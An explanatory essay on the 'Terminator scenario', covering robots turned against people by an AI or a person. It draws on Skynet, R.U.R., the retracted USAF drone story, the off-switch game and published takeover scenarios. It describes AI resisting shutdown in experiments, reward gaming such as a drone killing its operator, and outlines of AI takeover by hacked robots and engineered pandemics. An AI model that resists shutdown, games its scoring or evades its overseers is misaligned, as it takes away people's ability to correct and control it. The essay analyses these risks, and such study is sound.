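# The Terminator scenario: robots turned against humanity by an AI or by a person

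## What the Terminator scenario says

The Terminator scenario is a catastrophe in which many machines attack people, either because an artificial intelligence (AI) decides to attack or because a person orders it. The name comes from *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a robot assassin, and its 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*. The assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, appears late in a longer story about a military computer called Skynet, and that longer story is the part relevant to real machines. "Robot" here means any machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, so it includes small drones and armed vehicles as well as walking metal skeletons.

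The scenario has two versions. In the AI-driven version, an AI system chooses to attack, against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In the human-directed version, a person or group orders the attack and the machines obey. The films depict the first version, although the sequel also briefly illustrates the second.

### Skynet's story

In the 1984 film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the year 2029, describes a network of powerful new defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says the network became intelligent and saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side. It decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them.

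In the sequel, a company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of computers to the American military. The air force fits its stealth bombers with Cyberdyne computers, and the bombers then fly perfectly without crews. Because of that record, Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997 and removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, because it has worked out that Russia will fire back at the United States.

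Russia fires back. Machines then hunt the survivors, herd them into camps and force some of them to work. John Connor leads a human resistance that breaks Skynet's defences in 2029. Skynet sends the assassin back in time only after it has lost the war, aiming to kill Connor's mother before he is born.

Robots do surprisingly little of the killing in the Terminator scenario. Garden of Memory's *Judgment Day* (2025), a blog essay for the anniversary of the fictional war, quotes the narration that opens the sequel: "Three billion human lives ended on August 29, 1997." A nuclear exchange killed them, about half of everyone alive that year. On the first day, Skynet needed control of a nuclear arsenal and a correct guess about how an enemy would react. It did not need to fire the missiles that fell on America, because it could count on the Russians to do that. The "war against the machines" comes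 afterwards, when Skynet uses robots to try to kill the survivors.

### An older model

The plot is much older than the films. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of living tissue, which a factory on an island sells all over the world. European governments turn some of them into soldiers. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, secretly alters a few hundred to make them more like people. The robots revolt, and their printed orders are to kill every man and woman but to "save factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials" and then return to work. They win, but the manager's wife has burnt both copies of the manuscript that explains how to make a robot, and without it the robots will die out in about twenty years.

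### The five conditions

Take away the time travel and the speeches, and an attack of this kind depends on five things.

1. Dangerous machines exist in number.
2. One party controls many of them.
3. That party chooses to attack.
4. Defences fail.
5. The attacker can keep going without its victims' labour.

The scenario needs many robots because a single armed robot can do only about as much harm as a single gunman. In Čapek's play R.U.R., when Gall confesses that he altered some of the robots, the factory's bookkeeper, Busman, calculates that only about one in a million was changed and dismisses them as unimportant. He blames the sheer number of robots, since the firm had kept filling orders until the robots were stronger than the people who bought them. In the Terminator films, Skynet first attacks with missiles and pilotless bombers, and factories produce its hunting machines only afterwards.

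Large numbers of machines are harmless, or at least less harmful, if they answer to many different owners. Domin, the manager in the play, realises this after the first revolt. He plans to build a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, and to stir up hatred between them so that they can never combine. The plan is ugly and comes too late, but its reasoning is sound enough. Machines controlled by a thousand mutually suspicious owners may well cause wars, but they are unlikely to launch a single attack on everyone else. The second condition, that one party controls the machines, adds that danger. That party may be a person, a government, a single AI system, or many copies of a system that act together.

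The third condition is that a person or an AI chooses to attack. Weapons and central control are not enough to cause a catastrophe, since governments have kept large nuclear arsenals under central command for decades without launching them. The two versions of the scenario differ on this condition and share most of the others.

Defences include the off switch, loyal troops, radio jamming and strong doors. Fabry, an engineer in the play, electrifies the garden railing with twelve hundred volts and kills five robots before the rest storm the house. Skynet's operators try to switch it off, but they are too late. Many sensible people have found it hard to believe that everyone could be too late. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who was asked about extinction by AI in 2016 and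 replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, according to the paper, Schmidt had come to think that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use, which is closer to the human-directed version of the scenario than to the AI-driven one he had doubted.

The fifth condition is the least obvious. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and at present people supply all of these. An AI that killed everyone would have to run the power stations and mines by itself, or it would soon shut down. Both stories touch on this problem. Skynet keeps slaves, and Čapek's robots spare the factories but then discover that they lack the recipe for making more robots.

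Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, examine an objection to stories of AI catastrophe that resembles this list. They call it the checkpoints argument. It concerns a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every kind of thinking. Before it could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the entire economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and lose the power to shut it down. Somebody can refuse at each of these points. The weapons checkpoint corresponds to the first two conditions above, the shutdown checkpoint to the fourth, and the resources and economy checkpoints to the fifth. No checkpoint corresponds to the third, because the argument's proponents grant for the sake of discussion that an AI might have hostile goals. Blake Richards and his co-authors, whose essay is the most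 elaborate version the paper discusses, go further and argue that a superintelligence would want to *preserve* humanity, since people would be as basic to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that people will have real chances to intervene, but they doubt that intervention would work once a superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on the financial markets, shape public opinion with persuasive material and impersonate people online. By definition, it would plan better than anyone trying to contain it.

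This reply seems right about the off switch but less convincing about the economy. Trading and persuasion are ways of getting people to do things, so an AI that relied on them would still need people. It might persuade them to build an automated economy, after which it would no longer need them. But that would presumably require an enormous and very visible construction programme, and the dispute would then be about how long it would take and whether anyone would recognise its purpose in time. The reply also depends heavily on the AI being superintelligent. The checkpoints would still be mostly effective against a capable system that could not out-plan everybody.

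The fifth condition determines whether the attacker can outlast its victims, not whether it attacks. An AI that fails the condition could still attack because it misjudges its own needs or has no interest in surviving its victory. The robots in *R.U.R.* fail it and still kill nearly everybody.

### The two versions side by side

| | AI-driven version | Human-directed version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An AI system, against the wishes of the people responsible for it | A person or group, such as a ruler, a commander or a terrorist cell |
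| Motive | People stand in the way of some other goal, for instance because they can switch the system off | The familiar human ones: power, conquest, revenge, belief |
| How the attacker gains control of the machines | Its operators hand over control, as in the films, or it breaks into the machines, or it talks people into giving it access | The attacker already commands them, buys or builds them, or breaks into them |
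| What could stop the attack | Shutting the system down or cutting its links to the machines; rival forces; keeping machines on separate systems beforehand | Arresting or killing the leader; refusal by people in the chain of command; rival forces; jamming or disabling the machines |
| How it could end | People regain control, or the AI keeps lasting control over humanity's future (an AI takeover), or it runs down for want of supplies | The attacker wins and rules the survivors, or loses, or calls the machines off |

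The machines can be much simpler in the human-directed version. They need to move, find people and follow orders, but they don't need wishes of their own, self-awareness or an opinion about humanity. *Terminator 2* shows that the same model of machine can kill or protect people depending on whose orders it follows. The resistance reprograms a Terminator of the model that hunted Connor's mother in the first film, and sends it back to protect Connor as a boy. The boy discovers that it has to obey him and forbids it to kill anyone.

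Autonomous weapons, once somebody has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. If a person launches a swarm of these weapons to kill a group of people, the attack is still human-directed, even if the swarm picks out every victim by itself, because a person chose to attack.

The fifth condition also applies very differently to a human attacker and an AI. A dictator who turns robots on a rebellious province has the rest of the country to grow his food and repair his robots, and he probably wants subjects to rule. He only needs to be able to do without the work of the people he attacks, and often he can. The condition is a serious obstacle only for an attacker that intends to outlast humanity, which would be a strange aim for a person but is at least a coherent one for an AI.

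### Misuse and misaligned AI

People who study the risks of AI seldom use "Terminator" as a category. Swoboda and colleagues find that discussions of extinction by AI focus on two pathways, which match the two versions of the scenario fairly well.

One pathway is accidents and misuse. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, and the system does roughly what they want. The human-directed version of the scenario belongs here by extension, since the examples Swoboda and colleagues give involve pathogens and poisons, not robots. In one of them, researchers showed that an AI system chemists had designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. "Misuse" is also a slightly odd word for a robot army. A general who orders his armed robots to kill people does wrong by giving the order, but he is using the robots as their maker intended.

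The other pathway, which includes the AI-driven version, is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The usual argument starts from the difficulty of specifying what one wants. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could no longer eat. Skynet is a cruder example of the same problem, because its builders wanted protection from threats and the system classified them as threats. The argument then adds instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it achieve other goals. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a system that is off cannot finish any task.

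The pathways assume very different levels of technology. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the misalignment scenario typically requires an AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, while misuse can begin with much more limited systems. On that basis, the human-directed version could arrive earlier. It is also less likely to count as "existential", a word Swoboda and colleagues use mainly for human extinction, because a conqueror might kill millions but would usually stop short of killing everyone.

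The two versions also need different remedies, which can conflict. If engineers solved misalignment completely and every robot did exactly what its lawful commander ordered, an AI could no longer turn the robots against people, but their commander still could. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas these robots would always obey. Making robots more obedient therefore protects against the AI-driven version but may make the human-directed version more dangerous.

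Some critics of AI doom stories argue that serious danger always comes from the reckless, foolish or malicious things people do with AI, so society can work on those failings and spend little effort on preventing a machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and think it is partly right. Many AI risks would shrink if people behaved better, but the claim that human failings lie behind *every* such risk is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. If the critic answers that their failure to coordinate was also a human failing, then any technological disaster counts as human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone locate the danger. In the Terminator scenario, too, humans built Skynet and connected it to the missiles, so in a sense the fault is theirs, but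 no human commands the attack on August 29.

### Mixed cases

Real events might not fit the table's categories. Instead of operating a weapon itself, an AI might convince an officer that an enemy attack was already under way, or hire people through accounts that looked human, and let them give the orders. This case belongs with the AI-driven version even though people gave the orders, because the AI made the choice and the people would have refused had they understood what they were doing. Removing the officer would leave the real attacker in place. The classification is less clear if the helpers know what they are serving and approve of it, because there are then two attackers, and stopping either one may not stop the other.

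In a second kind of case, a person starts an attack and then loses control of it. For example, a man might set an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools or controlling machines, to attack his enemies, and let it copy itself onto computers he cannot reach. At first this is misuse, but the attack continues even if he regrets it or is arrested a week later. If the agent is only working through his original list of targets, it resembles a minefield whose owner has lost the map. If it has begun to add targets or to resist his attempts to recall it, the attack has become AI-driven. Čapek's Dr. Gall is a milder example, since he altered his robots without wanting a revolt. When Fabry asks whether he knew what might follow, Gall answers that he "was bound to reckon with such a possibility".

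An attack can also happen without anyone choosing it. Software might mistake a column of refugees for troops, or a commander might word an order more broadly than he meant and ten thousand machines might carry it out to the letter. Strictly, such cases fail the third condition, but they still kill people, and risk researchers do not ignore them. Swoboda and colleagues place accidents beside misuse, in the pathway that does not depend on an AI with aims of its own. But a badly worded order is also an example of the Midas problem, which is where their account of misalignment begins. A practical way to tell an accident from misalignment is to see what happens when the operators notice and tell the machines to stop. If the machines stop, it was an accident. If the system works around the command because stopping would leave its task unfinished, the AI is misaligned.

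## The Air Force drone said to have killed its operator

In May 2023 an American colonel told a conference in London that a drone in a simulation had got round an order to hold its fire by killing the operator who gave the order, because the operator was preventing it from scoring points. News outlets around the world repeated the story, but no simulation had taken place, and the colonel withdrew the story on 2 June. Its reasoning does not depend on a simulation, though, and shows how a machine without malice could come to attack its own side.

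### The talk and the correction

The colonel was Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He spoke at a summit on air combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held on 23 and 24 May. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, wrote a very long report on it, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The report covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

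In their account, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton told the audience. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

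The report went online on 26 May and got little attention for five days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI took the world by storm*, people then began posting screenshots of it on social media, often without mentioning that the killing had supposedly happened in a simulation. By the next day the story was in the news worldwide. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* first ran under a different headline, and the page's address still contains its words, "artificial intelligence enabled drone went full terminator in air force test".

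The Air Force denied the story. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he had misspoken, that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way. He still said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome".

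It is not entirely clear how Hamilton came to tell the story. "We were training it in simulation" is an odd way to introduce a hypothetical, and The War Zone wondered whether a headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where he commanded a group. But fact-checkers at the British broadcaster Channel 4 pointed out that the only source for the simulation appeared to have retracted his account. Without a second source, it is sensible to treat the drone as fictional.

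Even as fiction, this is a very small Terminator scenario. It has one drone and one victim, so it doesn't involve the first two conditions, large numbers of dangerous machines and one party controlling many of them. The drone would also run out of fuel within hours. The story is relevant to the third condition because it gives a reason a machine might choose an attack that nobody ordered, and to the fourth because the drone attacks the means of stopping it.

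### Scoring the drone's choices

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and earns one point for each site it destroys. The operator vetoes three of them, perhaps because they are next to hospitals. The drone earns seven points if it obeys, but it can earn ten if it kills the operator and destroys every site. The score counts only destroyed sites, so the drone loses no points for killing a person on its own side.

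The designers notice this and subtract 5 points for harming the operator. The drone now earns 5 points by killing him, less than it earns by obeying. But it can still earn 10 by cutting the radio link, which harms nobody.

The penalty also works only if it exceeds the points lost to vetoes. If the operator vetoes six sites in a day, the drone earns 4 points by obeying and 5 by killing him.

| What the drone does | Points if the operator vetoes three sites | Points if the operator vetoes six sites |
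|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 7 | 4 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts the radio link | 10 | 10 |

The designers could add a penalty for cutting the link, and another for flying behind a hill where the signal can't reach, but each penalty covers only a trick that somebody has already thought of. They could instead reward the drone for obeying. With one point for every veto it respects, obeying and cutting the link both earn 10, so neither choice scores better. With two points per veto, obeying earns 13, more than cutting the link, but ten vetoes would earn 20, so the highest-scoring plan is to propose only sites that the operator is certain to refuse.

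The War Zone asked why anyone would only deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when software could prevent it, for instance with a boundary that the drone's weapons cannot cross. There is also a problem with the veto, because a drone that needed permission to fire could not have fired on its operator, while one that didn't could have ignored his veto and left him alone. The story makes sense only under an unusual arrangement, such as one in which a "no" locks the weapon against the named site but leaves it free to hit anything else.

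Nobody competent would knowingly build that, which is probably why some military people found the story absurd. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...* (2023), Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says that it could not have happened as Hamilton described and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught the fault. He and Hamilton disagree less than they appear to, because a scoring system can reward a drone for killing its operator even though a decent review would keep that drone out of service.

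A drone could find such a trick through reinforcement learning, the method Hamilton was describing, in which a program tries out actions, receives points and gradually comes to repeat whatever scored well. It doesn't need to understand why an action scored well. Paul Scharre, a former army reconnaissance leader who has written several books on military AI, told DefenseScoop that surprises from such programs often come from taking instructions literally or finding a flaw in the scoring, and rarely involve "some higher-level understanding" and a decision to turn on the controller. His favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris, a game in which the player loses when the falling blocks pile up to the top. The program paused the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost.

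A drone that learned in this way would first have to hit the operator by chance, in a simulation programmed so that a bomb could kill him. It would then have to hit him often enough to form a habit, all in front of its trainers. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, said that one of her first thoughts on hearing the story was "this is why we test". Practice runs are less of a safeguard with a machine that can plan, because such a machine might work out what killing the operator would achieve without ever having tried it.

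### Instrumental goals

The argument about machines that plan is older than Hamilton's talk. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

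Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. He represents the goal by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is. He thinks advanced systems will come to fit this description even if their makers never wrote such a rule. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies, and once it has removed them all, it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

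The chess robot can't win any more games once it is off, so any future in which it is off gets a very low number, and staying on becomes an instrumental goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, extends this reasoning to killing a person, as in Hamilton's story. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, stopping the roboticist permanently also becomes a goal, because nothing in a chess score counts against murder.

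The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim, but Bostrom notes that the agent's goal has to reach some way into the future, and that a program that can copy itself may have no use for any particular body. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns without feeling a drive to, because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want.

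Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals as an aim, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. Hamilton's drone shows no sign of this aim. After it kills its operator, its trainers adjust the score and it accepts the new one. An agent of the kind Bostrom describes would have had a reason to prevent the adjustment, or to behave well until the trainers stopped watching. The drone in the story only exploits the rules it has, which is much easier to correct.

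In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires they have. That supports part of Bostrom's claim, but it is weaker than saying that agents would pursue these things in nearly every case.

Other critics deny that real systems must behave like maximisers. Human Progress, a website sceptical of AI doom, has published the objection that instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved animal. Evolution made animals cling to life, whereas engineers can give a machine goals that hold only under certain conditions and that people outside it control. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a blog at Utrecht University, argues more sharply that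 a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the chess positions it searches. More computing power will let the program see further ahead on the board, but it still can't choose to "disable the plug", because that is not a legal chess move.

This second objection is right about chess programs, and would be right about a drone that could only fire at a listed site or hold fire. It becomes weaker as the list of possible actions grows. A machine that can steer anywhere, aim at anything and send messages can include the operator in its search for a plan, even if the designers never thought of him as a target. The first objection seems correct too, since designers can try to make a goal conditional on human approval. But in the drone example, several reasonable attempts to do so left a loophole.

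### The off-switch game

One proposed solution is to stop treating the score as the truth about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. It describes an earlier attempt to make a robot accept shutdown by adding terms to its utility function. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, a problem similar to the drone's indifference at one point per veto. The robot in the paper instead aims to do what is best for a particular person, but is unsure what that is.

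The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better by 6 when it leaves the switch alone.

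Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a person who always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected good the robot would lose by switching itself off (7 in the example) and the expected harm it would do by acting at once (6).

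The result is weaker when the robot is more certain that its choice is right or when the person is less reliable. The table also includes a case in which the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| | Robot 70% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure | Robot certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Waits for a person who is always right | 7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Waits for a person who is wrong one time in ten | 5.7 | 8.9 | 9 |

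The robot that is 70% sure should still wait for the fallible person, and should override her only if she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure, that threshold drops to about 2%. The robot that is completely sure gains nothing from waiting, even for a perfect judge, and should override anyone who might make a mistake.

Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also model people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, rather than one time in ten regardless of the stakes, as assumed here. A robot would then have more reason to defer to people on serious matters. But the robot judges who is competent, and if it is confidently wrong about what people want, it will mistake their corrections for errors.

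*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too little doubt and too much, because a robot that is very unsure will defer so readily that it is no longer much use. A robot that learns from experience would tend to become more certain as it got better at its job, and so lose its reason to keep the switch.

Hamilton's drone has no uncertainty about its goal. A missile site is worth one point whatever the operator thinks, so his veto is only an obstacle. In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting for a person's decisions if it regards them as random and unrelated to whether the action is good. If the drone instead treated the score as a rough guide to what the operator wanted, his veto would be evidence that the site was a bad target, and killing him would destroy the drone's best source of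 information. The game assumes that the robot treats its goal this way, but nobody has a reliable way to build that into a drone. The game also assumes that the person is worth obeying, and a robot soldier's commander may not be.

### Putting a language model in Skynet's place

The robots in these arguments are simple abstractions. Many newer robots take their high-level decisions from a language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, including a great deal about right and wrong. Researchers can ask the model what it would do. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) did this with the plots of science fiction.

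They had a language model recall 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels, and list the moments at which a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model wrote a description of the situation, the choice the fictional machine made and some alternatives, good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. Three people then judged the answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including *The Terminator* and *R.U.R.*

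In the Skynet question, the machine is a defence network that has identified its creators as the greatest threat to global stability and is preparing a nuclear strike. Possible answers include launching, explaining its concerns to humanity and asking human experts to check its conclusion. The human judges rejected the launch and accepted the alternatives. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model under test, did the same when given a set of written rules.

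The main scores cover 189 answers on which all three judges agreed. The fictional machines' own choices matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini matched it 79.4% of the time without any rules, and up to 95.8% with a "constitution", a list of rules included in its instructions. One list that reached 95.8% was a revised version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he invented in the 1940s to keep the robots in his science fiction from harming people.

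These numbers are much stronger evidence that the model can recognise a decent choice than of how it would behave if it controlled missiles. It only classified listed answers, one at a time, as desirable or not, or as breaking the rules or not. It also knew the stories, since a model had written the questions from memory, and most people who know *The Terminator* could say that launching the missiles was wrong. Keeping only the unanimous answers probably made the test easier too, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge.

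In the same paper, the researchers also told Gemini to reverse its understanding of good and bad. Without a constitution, its score fell to 23.3%, while random guessing would have earned about 50%. To do so much worse than chance, the model had to know which answers were good and pick against them. If every one of its original judgements had flipped, it would have scored 20.6%. The revised Three Laws gave only modest protection, with a score of 45.0%. The most resistant constitution kept the score at 92.3%, but it had 128 rules and ran to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

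Sermanet and colleagues go further with what they call the Paperclip Paradox, named after an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because its makers told it to produce them. They argue that an AI that misunderstands its instructions so badly is unlikely to be capable enough to take over the world. That may well be true, but Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a system might understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still pursue something else. A test of understanding cannot rule that out, and Sermanet and colleagues list deception and hidden goals among the things their results do not cover.

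Evidence about how AI systems behave has to come from observing systems that act. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described a demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted shutdown. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance rarer but did not eliminate it.

In 2025 Palisade reported similar results from models working inside a computer. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than self-preservation did, because the models had a task to finish and a request to permit shutdown, and it was not clear which took priority. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which organises training in AI safety, tested this explanation on OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, the model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. When the instructions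 put shutdown above everything else, it complied in all 100.

That is good evidence about the cause in that experiment, though it comes from one model and a sample small enough that a true rate of two or three in a hundred could easily have been missed. It is less reassuring about robots in use. Palisade's original wording, which most human employees would have understood, had already asked the model to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and an operator who has to stop a drone in a hurry may not word the order any better.

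## Written accounts of an AI takeover that uses robots

Several researchers have described, step by step, how an AI might defeat humanity. Robots appear in most of these accounts, but engineered diseases do most of the killing. The robots spread the diseases, hunt survivors or take over the work that people used to do. The researchers mostly assume that the AI has a reason to attack, often an instrumental goal like the one in Tucker Hamilton's drone story, and concentrate on how it would attack.

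### Three takeover stories

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how governments should handle very powerful AI, contains the shortest story, a paragraph headed "A Simple Path to Catastrophe". Eric Schmidt, its second author, once expected people to switch off a dangerous AI in time.

It begins when one person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. Somebody has already tried this with a weak agent, ChaosGPT, whose instructions were to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. A stronger agent could copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money online as North Korea does, and blackmail its opponents. But Hendrycks and colleagues think it might take a more direct route:

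1. The AI breaks into humanoid robots, which by then work in warehouses, factories and homes.
2. It creates a mixture of biological weapons.
3. The robots spread them, and the disease leaves humanity unable to respond.
4. The AI gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking longer than a human lifetime if necessary.

The robots in this plan are couriers. The AI may not need them for that, since a contagious disease spreads by itself and a human courier who didn't know what was in the parcel could start the outbreak. Robots might be more useful in the second step, making the pathogen, which the paragraph covers in only a few words. That step takes careful laboratory work, and a robot that can stack boxes may be very bad at using a pipette. Hendrycks and colleagues call the plan "only one simplified baseline" and say that other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

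*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs in 2027 that its best AI is misaligned. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI then secretly designs a successor that serves the AI's aims instead of the company's.

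In 2028 the successor convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan production. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following instructions that the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories produce a million robots a month. Some of the output is weapons, including swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories.

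The two countries then make peace and replace their AI systems with a joint one, which inherits the hidden aims of both. It waits until mid-2030, then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which infect almost everyone unnoticed. It triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the remaining few, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Other robots scan the victims' brains for future study, and the robot economy spreads through the solar system.

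In this story, pathogens nearly complete the attack and drones finish it. The most important robots are the factory workers. They have been running a growing economy for about two years when the attack comes, so the AI can kill its human workforce without losing labor it needs.

The third story comes from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which describes possible emergencies so that the US government can plan for them. A company uses its AI to automate AI research, and within a few days to a few months the AI far surpasses the best human scientists. It wins the executives' trust with a series of breakthroughs and persuades them to give it more computing power. It then sets up a smaller AI in a remote data centre, outside the company's supervision.

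The smaller AI designs a biological weapon and releases it, disguising the attack as terrorism or a natural outbreak. The first pandemic is partly a distraction, since it disrupts infrastructure and makes it harder for the government to find the AI. Deadlier pandemics follow, along with famine. The AI also researches robots, chip manufacturing and nanomachines (machines too small to see) to rebuild the infrastructure it needs.

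Wasil and colleagues introduce this sequence with a different scenario, in which AI agents invent weapons such as self-replicating drones, the government deploys them for fear of falling behind its adversaries, and the weapons turn on humanity. This version is close to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but the detailed sequence doesn't use it.

They also say that their particular story "seems quite unlikely", because such a capable AI could probably think of a better plan. It might start a war between great powers, or use nanomachines to assassinate most human leaders at the same moment.

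| | Hendrycks and colleagues | *AI 2027* | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kills most people | Biological weapons | Biological weapons and a chemical trigger | A series of pandemics, then famine |
| Robots before the attack | Ordinary machines, which the AI hacks | A growing workforce, plus military drones | Military drones in the introduction, none in the detailed sequence |
| Robots during the attack | Spread the disease | Kill the survivors | No role in the detailed sequence |
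| Robots afterwards | Presumably do the rebuilding | Run the whole economy | Help to rebuild infrastructure |

In all three stories, the AI needs machines to replace human labour. Only in *AI 2027* does it build them before it attacks.

### Counting the robots

Robots are few compared with people, which helps to explain why these authors chose disease. If the world has 5 million robots, roughly the number of mechanical arms at work in its factories, there is one for about every 1,660 of its 8.3 billion people. If the number doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach one robot for every ten people. If it grew by 10% a year, it would take more than fifty.

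Most of these machines couldn't fight. A factory arm is usually bolted to the floor and can hurt only people within its reach. A robot vacuum cleaner might trip someone. Cars and drones are more worrying because they move fast and can carry things, but cars can't climb stairs and small delivery drones can't open doors.

Humanoid robots could in principle do all of this. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes the market for them as still new and says that many problems remain in building AI models that can control robots in varied situations. But the paper also finds it plausible that somebody could build a generally capable robot in the near future, and it cites another research group's view that widespread use of humanoids within a decade looks increasingly feasible.

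*AI 2027* imagines far more robots than the real world has, so its figures are a useful test. The story's factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, and the attack comes about eighteen months later. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the economy of the special zones would take about a year to double on its own, but it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy. The table assumes that robot production grows at the same rate as that economy, that no robots wear out, and that the earlier stock is small enough to ignore.

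| Time for production to double | Robots built by mid-2030 | People per robot |
|---|---|---|
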